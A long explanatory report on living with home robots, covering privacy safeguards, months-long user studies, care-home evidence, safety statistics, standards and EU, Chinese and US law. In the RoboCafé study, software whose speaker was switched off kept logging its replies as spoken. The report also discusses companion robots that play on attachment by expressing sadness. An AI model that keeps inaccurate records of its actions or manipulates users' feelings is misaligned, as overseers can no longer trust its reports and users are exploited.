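Keeping less data makes accidents harder to investigate. If the robot scalds someone, investigators will want to know what it saw and did beforehand. A sensible compromise is to overwrite recordings after ten minutes or so, unless there has been a collision, a fall or a complaint. The robot would then lose most of the recordings it could use to learn from its ordinary mistakes, but the woman could donate particular ones, such as a failed attempt to fold a towel with nobody in view.

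A recording light takes away almost nothing from what a robot can do. It should run on the same circuit as the camera, so that software can't turn the camera on and leave the light off. It also needs one clear meaning. NEO's ear rings also show things such as battery level and attention, which a visitor could easily mistake for a sign that an operator is present.

Physical switches give more certainty but take away more of what the robot can do. A robot with covered cameras can't safely carry tea, and one with its microphones disconnected won't hear a cry for help. A humanoid would have to sit down before anyone covered its cameras. For everyday use, a switch that disconnects the robot from all networks seems more useful. The robot could keep doing whatever it can do offline, while no operator, relative or distant intruder could look in. Unplugging the router would not be enough, because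 a robot with 5G may have its own connection. However, the switch would delay security updates and calls for help, and the robot could still send out recordings made offline once it reconnected, unless it deleted them first.

An audit log, which records who connected, when, and what they kept, barely affects what the robot can do. It can't prevent an intrusion, and few people will read one every week, so the robot should also announce unusual connections. The woman should be able to show the carer the entries for the carer's own shifts. Remote workers have a claim to privacy too, and The Robot Report recommends protecting operators' anonymity and disclosing when a person is in control. The log could identify each operator by a permanent number, which 1X could match to a name if the woman complained.

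## What happens when people live with a robot for months or years?

A household needs much longer to find out whether a robot saves anybody work, and whether people grow fond of it or bored with it, than to check its cameras and passwords. Most long studies so far have been of machines far simpler than the one in the example household, such as vacuum cleaners and talking toys, because few other robots could run for months without an expert nearby.

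### The novelty effect

The *novelty effect* is interest in a new device that fades with familiarity. *Robots in the Wild* (Sung, Christensen and Grinter, 2009) contrasts this early interest with the habits that persist once a product is no longer new. It cites a guide robot that people began to ignore after a few days, and a classroom robot that pupils played with less and less over nine weeks.

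Short studies can therefore favour the wrong robot. Suppose that the number of times a household uses a robot each week follows

$$u(t)=b+n\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $b$ is the use that lasts, $n$ is the extra use due to novelty, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the novelty fades. The next table compares an entertaining robot ($b=1$, $n=9$) with a useful one ($b=4$, $n=2$), taking $\tau$ as three weeks for both. The numbers are invented.

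| Time since delivery | Entertaining robot, uses a week | Useful robot, uses a week |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 10 | 6 |
| Two weeks | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Two months | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Six months | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Even a two-week trial would pick the entertaining robot, which the household has almost stopped using by the end of the second month.

A one-hour study also misses rare events. If a robot runs for eight hours a day and gets badly stuck once a month, a one-hour test has about a 0.4% chance of including the problem. A study that short can't show whether a 78-year-old woman will lose strength because the robot fetches everything for her.

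Sung and colleagues suggest that studies should last at least two months. In their study, people's use of a robot vacuum cleaner changed more between two weeks and two months than between two and six months. But one household began to use its robot regularly only in the fifth month, and reports of technical problems increased after the second month.

A robot's novelty wears off before using it becomes a habit. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2018), in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, found that novelty had gone after about two months, but most people had not yet settled into steady use. They cite research in which new habits took an average of 66 days to form, ranging from 18 to 254. Habits may take longer to form with a home robot that gains new skills with each update, because each update brings back a little novelty.

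### A talking rabbit in 70 homes

De Graaf and colleagues placed a robot called Karotz in 70 homes for up to six months. It was a plastic rabbit, 30 centimetres high, that read out the news and weather, played the radio and gave reminders. They gave questionnaires to the households and interviewed a smaller group of 21 people at six points:

| Time | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| Two weeks before delivery | 21 |
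| Day of delivery | 21 |
| Two weeks after | 18 |
| One month after | 17 |
| Two months after | 13 |
| Six months after | 7 |

Two-thirds of the participants had left by the end, which makes the later interviews hard to interpret. Those who remained were more positive about the robot's benefits, partly because those who rejected it had left. For example, if 14 people rate a robot 4 out of 10 and seven rate it 8, the average is 5.3. If the 14 leave, the average rises to 8 without anybody changing their mind. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, which covers the same 70 households, reports that people's ratings fell at first and rose later. It attributes the rise to familiarity. That may be right, but departures could produce the same pattern.

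People's reasons for giving up the robot changed over time. *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?* (De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk, 2017) concludes that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use at first, and useful later if people are to keep using it. Karotz, the robot in the study, did little that a smartphone couldn't, and it didn't speak Dutch, so participants had to use English or German. A more capable robot might well keep more of its users.

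Most of the people who stayed had become attached to their robot rabbits. One woman compared hers to a pet and called it part of the family. Most of those who still talked about the rabbit's benefits valued its companionship more than its practical functions. Since the participants got their robots free, we can't tell from the study how many would have paid for that companionship.

### How homes change around a vacuum cleaner

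Robot vacuum cleaners do a job that people already want done, and households kept them for longer. Sung and colleagues gave one to each of 30 American households and made 149 visits over six months. Only one household dropped out before the last visit. But households could stay in the study without using the robot. After two weeks, one household ticked 10 of 11 activities on a list of things people do with the robot, including cleaning, but after six months it ticked none.

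As the robot became ordinary, people found it harder to describe how they used it. One woman said she didn't keep track of it any more than she kept track of her refrigerator. Some people who had neglected the robot told the researchers how often they should have used it rather than how often they did. The researchers got better answers when they asked people to mark on a floor plan where the robot had cleaned. This method would also suit a study of a more capable home robot.

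*Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) divides living with a robot into four stages: expecting it, trying it, adapting to it, and either continuing to use it or stopping. Adapting often involves changing the home. In an earlier study of families with robot vacuum cleaners, reported in Live Science's *Helpful Robot Alters Family Life*, some families decided that keeping clutter off the floor was worth the effort to have a robot that could clean under furniture. A family with fringed rugs concluded that the robot didn't suit their kind of house. These families made their own choices, whereas in worse cases people have changes forced on them.

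In *Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot*, Fink, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) repeated the American study with nine Swiss households. After six months, three had adopted the robot, four used it to some extent and two had rejected it. A household's previous cleaning habits did not reliably predict whether it adopted the robot. A man who used to vacuum once a month ran the robot every day, while a family that vacuumed every day tried it a few times and gave up. A father with a background in robotics also rejected it.

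In participants' cleaning diaries, ordinary vacuuming fell from 17% of all cleaning tasks before the robot arrived to 8% after six months. Use of the robot fell too, so the drop in vacuuming may not mean that the robot saved labour. Fink and colleagues suspect that taking part in the study had made people clean more at the beginning. Long studies have to allow for this effect as well as for novelty.

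### A month of games with autistic children

People's interest in a robot matters less if what they learn from it lasts after the robot is gone. Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018), in *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, tested this with a robot that played games with autistic children and a caregiver for half an hour a day over 30 days. Fourteen families enrolled and 12 finished. The robot worked without a remote operator and adjusted the difficulty of the games to each child's performance.

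The children stayed interested. They played for 27 minutes on average in their first five sessions and 25 in their last five. The main test, which took place away from the robot, measured *joint attention*, the ability to share a focus with another person, for example by following their gaze. Nine children had usable results:

| Time of test | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot's first session | 16.9 |
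| First day with the robot | 15.7 |
| Last day with the robot | 20.9 |
| 30 days after the last session | 18.2 |

The gain during the month was unlikely to be due to chance. A month later, about half of it remained, which was no longer statistically significant. Measured from the very first test, the remaining gain was only 1.3 points. Caregivers also reported more eye contact and conversation, but they knew about the treatment and may have hoped to see an improvement.

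No comparison group played similar games with a caregiver but without a robot, so the daily half-hour with a caregiver may explain some of the gain. *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* describes other studies that did compare robots with people. In one, 30 autistic children did equally well with either partner. In another, five children also had similar results with both, but the robot had to give more prompts. A robot could still be worthwhile, because few families can get a therapist every day.

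### A coffee robot and a humanoid flatmate

Studies in public places can show how people treat a robot when they meet it again. *RoboCafé in the Open* (Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that made coffee and chatted with customers in an American university building. It ran for 15 days, but the researchers had to discard three days of data because of setup mistakes. In the other 12 days, it took 148 orders from 108 people.

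People talked to the robot less on return visits. On first visits it typically answered six remarks from the customer or their companions, but on half of the return visits it answered none. This could be a novelty effect, but it could also reflect a change in how the robot talked. The robot made small talk on most days of the first two weeks but talked only about the order throughout the third. Return visits were more likely than first visits to fall in that third week. Three regulars made 22 of the 40 return visits, so their habits had a large effect on the results.

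The robot was meant to remember customers by their email addresses, but it recognised only 16 of the 40 return visits. One regular typed different gibberish each time, so the robot greeted them as a newcomer on every visit. Face recognition would have fixed this, but the team avoided it to protect privacy. Another customer turned the speaker off, and the software kept generating replies and recording them as spoken, so these exchanges looked like normal conversations in the robot's logs.

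Emily Kate Genatowski, a doctoral student in digital humanities, shares a flat in Vienna with a Unitree G1 humanoid called Tova. Theirs is the closest case to the example household. Her account is one person's experience rather than a study, and she has a financial interest in the subject. The Recursive's *what really happens when you live with a humanoid robot* notes that she founded a start-up concerned with liability for robots.

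Alvy (2026), in *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»*, summarises a talk she gave about her first year living with Tova, a humanoid robot. Tova detects obstacles but gestures as it talks, and it broke cups, vases and all her wine glasses. When she tried to add it to her household insurance, the company thought she was joking. Some friends wanted the robot at their parties, and others didn't want it near them. She learned to keep it away from schools, churches and homes with small children. One mother encouraged her children to talk to it, but the next day an elderly man pretended to give it a firm handshake and tried to wrench its arm off.

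These events show that difficulties can come from visitors, insurers and passers-by as well as from the owner, but not how common such difficulties are. A study that interviews only owners would miss some of them.

### Effects on residents with dementia

The best controlled evidence comes from care homes, much of it from studies of PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal that moves and makes sounds when stroked. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to one of three groups. Residents in the first group had PARO for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. The second group had an identical seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the third had their usual care.

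In video recordings, residents with the working robot seal looked at it more and talked more than those with the switched-off one. They also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents with usual care. But the working seal was no better than the switched-off one for mood or agitation, and the three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. Much of the benefit seems to come from having something soft to hold, which costs far less than a robot.

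A smaller trial found effects that lasted longer. *Effects on Symptoms of Agitation and Depression in Persons With Dementia Participating in Robot-Assisted Activity* (Jøranson, Pedersen and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial with 60 residents of Norwegian nursing homes that compared 12 weeks of group sessions with PARO to usual care. Three months after the sessions ended, agitation and depression had improved in the PARO group relative to the usual-care group. But the usual-care group had no extra sessions, so the benefit may have come from regular company, with the robot as a reason to meet.

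Many other studies are too small or too short to add much. *A Systematic Review of Robotic Rehabilitation for Cognitive Training* includes a four-week study of 16 older people and a two-day study of people with intellectual disabilities.

### Effects on care staff

A robot can help residents while making more work for staff, or save staff time without benefiting residents. Japan is a good place to study staffing because many of its nursing homes have bought robots with public subsidies. Homes that buy robots may differ from others in many ways, so *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) uses local differences in subsidies to estimate the robots' effect on staffing. If subsidies affect staffing only by making robots cheaper, staffing differences that follow the subsidies are probably due to the robots.

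They found that robots increased employment, mainly of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, which the researchers think reflects a lighter workload, perhaps with fewer night shifts. Nurses may differ on whether a lighter workload is worth the lower pay.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), by the same three researchers, followed nursing homes over time. Homes that adopted robots kept more of their staff, and their care workers spent a larger share of their time on tasks that need a human touch. Residents had fewer pressure sores, and staff restrained them less often. The link with staffing was strongest for monitoring equipment, such as sensors that alert staff when somebody gets out of bed. The results are therefore encouraging for automation in care but provide little evidence about robots with arms.

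In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes the months he spent in a Japanese care home that was trying out three robots. All three made extra work for staff. Care workers soon stopped using a lifting robot because wheeling it from room to room took too long. A humanoid that led exercises needed a care worker beside it to get residents to join in. Staff also had to supervise the robot seal PARO because one resident kept trying to remove its fur.

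These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a bed sensor works in the background, whereas somebody has to fetch, clean and supervise a robot that residents hold or follow. The interviews in *Healthcare professionals’ experiences with the SARA robot in long-term care* also had mixed results. Staff reported more job satisfaction and could offer care, such as daily physiotherapy, that they usually had no time for. The effect on their workload varied, and some residents accepted the robot one day and refused it the next.

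### Attachment and deception

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that companion robots for older people depend on deception. In his view, a pet's company is valuable because the animal really responds to its owner. A robot has no feelings for anybody, so a person can get the same benefit only by mistaking what it is. He holds that people have a duty to see the world accurately, and that designers who encourage the mistake act wrongly.

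The first step of this argument is doubtful, because people can enjoy a pretence without believing it, as they do with novels. A participant in Sung and colleagues' study renamed her vacuum cleaner from Andreas to Ricky because he seemed "more like a Ricky", though she presumably knew it was a vacuum cleaner. In the Australian trial, a seal that did nothing improved people's mood about as much as one that moved.

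This reply is weaker for people with dementia, who may believe that the seal is alive. Constantly correcting them would be cruel, and human carers also go along with harmless mistakes. It seems more useful to ask how the attachment affects them. Wright describes a resident who refused to eat or go to bed without PARO beside her. It is good if the robot comforts her at bedtime, but being unable to eat without it is a problem for her and for the staff, who would have to manage if it broke.

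Deception is worse when it hides something people would want to know. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes a robot that acts as if it had feelings from one that conceals what it can do. If a robot turns its head away while another camera keeps recording, someone living with it has good reason to feel betrayed, whether or not they are fond of it.

Companies also have a financial reason to encourage attachment. In June 2026 the Chinese company UBTech launched a range of lifelike humanoids for "emotional companionship", the cheapest at about $17,600. Pre-orders had passed 13,000 by July, according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). Two industry bodies have issued ethical guidance for such machines. UBTech says its robots are not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners, but that label won't determine how a lonely owner feels after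 a year. A more practical safeguard would be to forbid a robot from expressing sadness when its owner wants to cancel a subscription, switch it off or go out with friends.

### Loss of human contact

The long studies offer some evidence that robots can bring people together, despite the fear that families and care providers will send a robot instead of a person. Visitors talked about the Karotz rabbit, at least in the early months. Groups at RoboCafé talked much more around the robot than people on their own did. Scassellati and colleagues designed their games so that the child had to involve a caregiver, and caregivers reported more communication with other people too.

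None of this tests what happens when somebody can save money by reducing human care. Suppose the robot takes over half an hour of the carer's work each weekday. If the carer spends that time talking with the woman, the woman gains about 130 hours of company a year. But she loses the same amount if whoever pays for the visits shortens them by half an hour. The robot performs identically in both cases, so no test of the robot alone can settle the dispute.

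The people involved are also likely to disagree about the decision. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, a review from October 2026, points out that staff may value automation that saves time, while families may put human contact first. Care providers could record how many hours residents spend with other people before and after a robot arrives. If the hours fall, someone should have to explain why and ask the residents whether they mind.

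### Loss of skills and strength

People can lose abilities they stop using, and older people can lose them fast. In *Effect of 10 Days of Bed Rest on Skeletal Muscle in Healthy Older Adults* (2007), Kortebein and colleagues found that volunteers lost almost a kilogram of lean tissue from their legs in those 10 days. People with home robots are not confined to bed, so any loss would be much slower. None of the home studies described here measured such a loss, and six months with a robot vacuum cleaner would probably be too weak a test to show one.

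Some evidence points in the other direction. In one family in the American vacuum-cleaner research, a 13-year-old girl adopted the robot, moved it into her bedroom and began cleaning the room every week without being nagged. In the Swiss study, children and teenagers did 21% of the vacuuming but only 1% of all cleaning. But operating a robot is a different skill from sweeping a floor, and someone who can only operate the robot will have trouble when it breaks.

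A robot can also do part of a task. It might carry the full kettle while the woman makes the tea, or walk beside her to the kitchen instead of going in her place. This takes longer, so a robot designed to finish tasks quickly probably wouldn't offer it. She could choose in advance which tasks she wants to keep, and her carer could check every few months whether she can still do them.

### Effects on children

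Children often lose interest in robots quickly. *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* followed 321 children aged eight and nine who had a small toy robot called Cozmo at home for eight weeks. Few rejected it at the start, but their acceptance fell over time, most sharply after two to four weeks. Lasting dependence on a simple toy therefore seems unlikely, but a robot that can hold a conversation and remember a child may keep the child's interest longer.

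People can stay attached to a robot after they stop using it. *The robot that stayed*, a 2025 follow-up of families with a "retired" social robot, found that emotional attachment and symbolic meaning helped explain why they kept it. Keeping a robot for these reasons may be no more worrying than keeping an old teddy bear.

Another concern is that children will misunderstand what a robot is. In *"Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now"* (2012), Kahn and colleagues had 90 children and teenagers watch an experimenter put a robot into a closet despite its spoken objections. Most believed it was intelligent and had feelings, but they didn't think it was entitled to freedom. The children had spent only about 15 minutes with the robot, which a person was secretly controlling, so they might not still believe this after a month of seeing it fail at simple tasks.

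The youngest schoolchildren studied were nine, so we can learn little from these studies about a four-year-old who sees a robot every weekend and may learn how to give orders from the way his grandmother talks to it. His parents could tell him it is a machine and still expect him not to kick it, if only because a damaged robot might fall on him.

### Who keeps the robot running?

Household robots take over some chores but create others. *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation*, a study of 24 people with devices such as robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, identifies breakdowns and the need for people to step in as one of its main themes. Someone has to empty the machine, free it when it gets stuck on a rug and work out why it has stopped. In the Swiss study, women did 69% of the cleaning and accounted for 67% of the robot's use, so the robot barely changed who did the work.

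Breakdowns are hardest on people who can't fix them. A disabled participant in the American study became so frustrated when her vacuum cleaner failed that she accused the researchers of programming it to break. In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, researchers chose a participant with care workers nearby who could restart the robot. According to the October 2026 review, care homes may have maintenance teams, while in private homes relatives often handle setup and troubleshooting. The review also says that staff may disable a capable system if its alerts are a burden.

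Anyone calculating how much time a robot saves should therefore count everyone's time. Suppose the robot saves the woman 40 minutes a day, or 20 hours a month. The carer spends ten minutes each weekday clearing up after it, and the woman's son spends two hours a month on updates and repairs. The three of them together still gain about 14 hours a month, but the carer loses nearly four. If she is paid by the visit, she does that work unpaid. The simplest remedy is to add this work to her duties and pay her for it.

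### When the company stops supporting the robot

Moxie was a small talking robot for children aged about five to ten, sold for $799 by the American company Embodied. *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie*, the company's 2020 account of the robot, presents it as a way to practise social and emotional skills. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing after an investor withdrew from a funding round. Moxie relied on the company's servers to hold a conversation, so it would stop working. Ars Technica's *Startup will brick $800 emotional support robot for kids without refunds* (2024) reported that most owners would not get their money back. Embodied prepared a letter to help parents explain the news, and some parents posted videos of their children crying.

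The outcome was a little better than the announcement suggested. Embodied released an update that let a Moxie connect to a server run by its owner, and former employees helped develop free software for this, called OpenMoxie, so the robot could keep talking without the company. But somebody had to install the update before the original servers closed, run the software on a home computer and pay for access to a language model. A parent who works with computers could do this in an evening. Many other parents probably lacked the technical skills, and their children lost a companion as a result.

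Companies that make home robots are often young, and owners may want to keep a robot for ten years. If a company had a 5% chance of closing or dropping the product each year, support would end within ten years about 40% of the time. Losing a robot that did physical work would also be a greater loss than Moxie's owners had. After two years with one, the woman might have fewer hours of care, be weaker and no longer be used to managing alone.

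A manufacturer could reduce the harm by making the robot's basic functions work without its servers from the first day. It could also let owners export the robot's memory of their preferences, and set aside money for a year of security updates in case the company fails. A robot that loses its connection should at least put down whatever it is carrying and move out of the doorway. The household can prepare too, by keeping the carer's place open and trying one day a month with the robot switched off. If the woman can't manage that day, she and her family will know before the company closes that she needs other help.

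## How can a robot be shown to be safe enough, and who answers for harm?

A household that depends on a robot needs to know how likely the robot is to hurt somebody and who will pay if it does. A record of use without injuries is evidence of safety, but it has to be very long to show that serious injuries are rare.

### How much an injury-free record proves

Suppose that serious injuries happen independently, at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-rn}$, which falls to 5% when

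$$r=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one injury would have been more than 95%.

If 1,000 robots each work eight hours a day for a year, they work 2.92 million hours in total. If they cause no serious injury in that time, the upper bound on the injury rate is about one per million hours. At that rate, a million homes with one robot each, working the same hours, could have up to 3,000 serious injuries a year, though the real number may be far lower. To show that serious injuries happen in fewer than one home in 10,000 each year, a company would need 30,000 robots to work for a year without causing any. A single injury would raise the bound to 4.7 divided by $n$.

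If the roughly 7,000 full-size humanoids in IFR's sales count for 2025 all worked these hours for a year without a serious injury, the bound would be about 0.15 serious injuries per million hours. But these are commercial robots, so we could infer little from the figure about homes.

The calculation assumes that every hour carries the same risk. The bound is much weaker if we count only the hours that resemble the situation we care about. In the next table, one home in 20 has a small child.

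| Hours counted | Total hours | Upper bound per million hours | Injuries per home per year, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 homes for a year | 2,920,000 | 1.0 | 0.003 |
| The 50 homes with a small child | 146,000 | 21 | 0.06 |
| All homes since an update 30 days ago | 240,000 | 12.5 | 0.04 |
| All homes since last night's update, after one day | 8,000 | 375 | 1.1 |

The last two rows are too pessimistic if the update changed only how the robot folds towels, because most of the older record would still apply. But the company would have to show that nothing else had changed, which is hard when one set of weights controls many skills. If the robots also learn at home, they soon differ from one another, so their records no longer describe exactly the same machine.

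Missing reports also weaken the bound. If owners report only half of all serious injuries, a record with no reports gives a bound of $6/n$. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of strength, never appear as an injury on a particular day.

### What can supplement counting

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the claim "this robot will not scald a child", the argument might be that the robot carries hot drinks only in lidded mugs, that the lids hold when a mug falls, and that the robot puts drinks out of a child's reach. Drop tests would support the second step, and trials with a child-sized dummy would support the third. This structure lets critics challenge each step separately. In the example household, the argument would fail if the woman took the lid off because she prefers her tea without one.

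Safety cases can also fail because the people writing them already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the work of preparing it suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A home robot's safety case needs a reviewer whom the manufacturer can't dismiss, and somebody has to revise it when the household gets a dog or the user's grip weakens.

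In a *staged release*, a company sends new software to a few robots first and to more if nothing goes wrong. This catches common faults much better than rare ones. Suppose an update causes ten serious injuries per million hours of use. If 100 robots ran it eight hours a day for two weeks, there would be only an 11% chance of an injury that revealed the problem. If 1,000 robots then ran it for another two weeks, there would still be a 29% chance that neither stage caused an injury. In that case, a third stage with 10,000 robots would seriously injure about 11 people in two weeks.

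Near misses give an earlier warning than injuries do. If, for illustration, there were 100 hard bumps for every serious injury, the first hundred robots would record about 11 bumps in two weeks. Nobody knows the real ratio for home robots. The first homes also need to resemble the later ones, but 1X is starting with its own employees, who are probably fitter than a frail woman of 78 and quicker to notice a fault.

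*Monitoring in use* means recording events such as bumps and emergency stops for as long as the robots are working. It can reveal a rise in these events, but it misses harm that the robot doesn't sense, such as a child being burned by a hot cup ten minutes after the robot put it down. More monitoring also means sending more information out of the home.

Incident reporting can fill some of these gaps, because people can describe what the robot missed. But owners may not report accidents that seem partly their own fault, and carers may not report them for fear of losing their jobs. As with robotaxis, nobody can calculate an incident rate from the reports unless the company also publishes how much its robots were used.

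The last method is for a regulator to approve a range of updates in advance. American medical-device law already allows this. The manufacturer describes the changes it plans to make and how it will test them, and once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without applying for approval each time. A plan for a home robot might allow new ways of gripping cups, as long as the arm's speed limit stays the same and the robot passes a fixed set of handover tests.

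Such a plan can fail in two ways. Small permitted changes can add up to a large one unless the tests also compare each version with the one first approved. An update may also be safe on the test robots but dangerous when combined with a behavior that one robot has learned at home.

### Which standards cover a humanoid at home?

Technical standards are voluntary in principle, but in the EU some have legal effect. If a machine meets a *harmonised standard*, which the EU has officially recognised for a particular law, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers can use other technical solutions, but then they have to show that these are good enough (Mahler, 2024, *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*).

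The most relevant standard for the example household is ISO 13482, which covers physical contact between people and robots and the reliability of safety systems. ISO registered the final draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, in July 2025 but had not published that edition as of June 2026. There seem to be no reports of publication since, so the 2014 edition apparently remains in force.

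ISO 25785-1, the standard for actively balanced robots, is at an earlier stage. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. A third project, ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, would set requirements common to industrial and service robots.

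| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical robots | Final draft |
| ISO 25785-1 | Actively balanced robots in workplaces that restrict public access | Household use, and robots that a person steers entirely by remote control | Committee draft |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Robots already covered by ISO 13482 or the industrial standard ISO 10218, and lifting people | Working draft |

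At least one of these standards applies to a humanoid in a flat. ISO refers readers of the balanced-robot draft to ISO 13482 for robots in non-industrial places. But experts are writing the detailed rules on balance for workplaces, while the standard for homes has to cover everything from small wheeled machines to humanoids. In the 2025 presentation *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, a director of the standards body ASTM, called stability the main safety concern for humanoids and said that no current standard fully addressed it. A robot falling on someone at home is therefore one of the most worrying events, and also the one with the least specific guidance.

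The standards also have smaller gaps. An earlier draft of the service-robot standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contained no requirements for carrying people, which would matter if the woman wanted help getting from her bed to a chair. None of the three published scopes mentions robots that keep learning after delivery. Prather adds that existing standards overlook untrained users and the emotional influence a humanlike robot may have on them.

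ISO could extend the balance rules to homes once it finishes the industrial version. Starting with workplaces is reasonable because the adults there are trained and a closed gate can keep other people out. But companies have already begun taking orders for home humanoids, so the household rules may come well after the robots are in homes.

### What EU law requires before a robot goes on sale

The main dates for home robots in the EU are close together:

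| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| September 2026 | Manufacturers must report security weaknesses that attackers are exploiting |
| 9 December 2026 | New liability rules apply to products placed on the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's duties begin for high-risk uses on its own list |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's duties begin for high-risk AI in other regulated products, and equivalent rules for machinery must apply by then |

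Several requirements in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, suit a learning robot well, although its rules never use the word "robot". The manufacturer must assess hazards from the way it intends the machine to evolve, and must prevent learned changes that could create a dangerous situation. The robot must keep within its "defined task and movement space". It should also tell people what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand. One provision refers to "human-machine coexistence in a shared space without direct collaboration", which is the industrial sense of coexistence.

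Some of these rules are hard to apply to a general-purpose robot. A welding arm has a defined task, but a robot that takes spoken requests may get a new one every hour. A humanoid may also fall over when its battery fails, which makes it hard to meet the rule that losing power must not create a hazard. If current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the regulation lets the manufacturer come as close as possible. It also does not require an emergency stop where one would not reduce the risk. Regulators and courts will have to decide how far makers of humanoids can rely on these exceptions.

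Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves, but an independent body must check systems that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to ensure a safety function. This gives engineers a reason to keep the learned policy separate from a fixed safety filter, because the policy may not need the outside check if only the filter protects people. Nobody outside the company might then check for dangers that a collision filter can't prevent, such as a robot putting bleach next to the squash.

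The Machinery Regulation may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, and any robot with wifi is radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner seems to be a household appliance, but it is less clear whether a humanoid with two arms is one. A manufacturer might prefer to call the humanoid an appliance, in which case it would still have to meet the EU's general safety rules for consumer products.

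At least one company has treated its humanoid as machinery. AiMOGA Robotics, part of the Chinese carmaker Chery, said in 2025 that its Mornine was the first humanoid to obtain EU certification for machinery safety, radio equipment and cybersecurity, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). The testing organisation TÜV Rheinland assessed it under the old machinery rules. The certificates are evidence that a humanoid can pass the existing tests, but not of how it will behave around a four-year-old.

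The AI Act now affects machinery mostly indirectly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July 2026, removed machinery from the products directly subject to the act's high-risk duties. The European Commission must instead write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by a French workplace-risk body, says that the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that much depends on what the Commission writes.

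Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the move because AI is taking over jobs that mechanical safeguards used to do. The criticism will be right if the new rules turn out weaker. The same amendment also postponed the direct duties by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028, so the move itself adds no further delay if the Commission meets its deadline.

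The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that manufacturers must assess risks even before harmonised standards exist, and take account of current science and technology to avoid liability.

### China and the United States

In August 2026 China's industry ministry published a draft guideline that proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the standards would cover testing, grades of capability, safety, ethics and effects on society. Public comments closed on 23 September, and there seem to be no reports of a final version.

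The draft's most useful idea for households may be a unique identifier for each humanoid. If an accident report included it, investigators could find out which software the robot was running and whether others of the same type had done the same thing. But the details reported so far concern industrial sites more than homes. A target number of standards is also a poor measure of safety, since one good test for falls near people would help the woman more than ten standards for connectors.

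The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation and seems to have no federal law written specifically for home robots. A company can generally sell one without prior approval. Federal product-safety law requires the company to report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and regulators can seek a recall. New American robot standards mostly concern workplaces. For example, Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes a standard on the duties of companies that use mobile robots in industry.

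Americans therefore rely more on lawsuits after an injury. State law governs these cases, and in most states an injured person can claim for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The risk of being sued gives companies a strong financial reason to prevent injuries, but only if people can afford to sue and find out what went wrong. It also does little to deter a start-up that has no money to pay damages. Approval in advance, by contrast, can delay a useful robot because of dangers that never materialise.

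### A learned habit, an update and a broken wrist

Suppose the woman lives in an EU country and buys her robot in March 2027. Whenever it pauses in the kitchen doorway to let her pass, she waves it on, because she would rather sit down. After a few months it has learned not to wait there. One night the manufacturer sends an update that makes the robot hold its elbows further out, which keeps trays steadier. The next morning the carer is standing in the doorway, and the robot knocks her over and breaks her wrist.

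If the robot saved enough data, engineers could replay the scene in simulation with and without each change:

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits at the doorway | No contact | No contact |
| Robot has learned not to wait | Passes with its elbows in | Hits the carer |

Neither change is dangerous alone. The manufacturer could truthfully say that the update passed every test, and the woman could say, also truthfully, that her robot had gone through that doorway safely for weeks.

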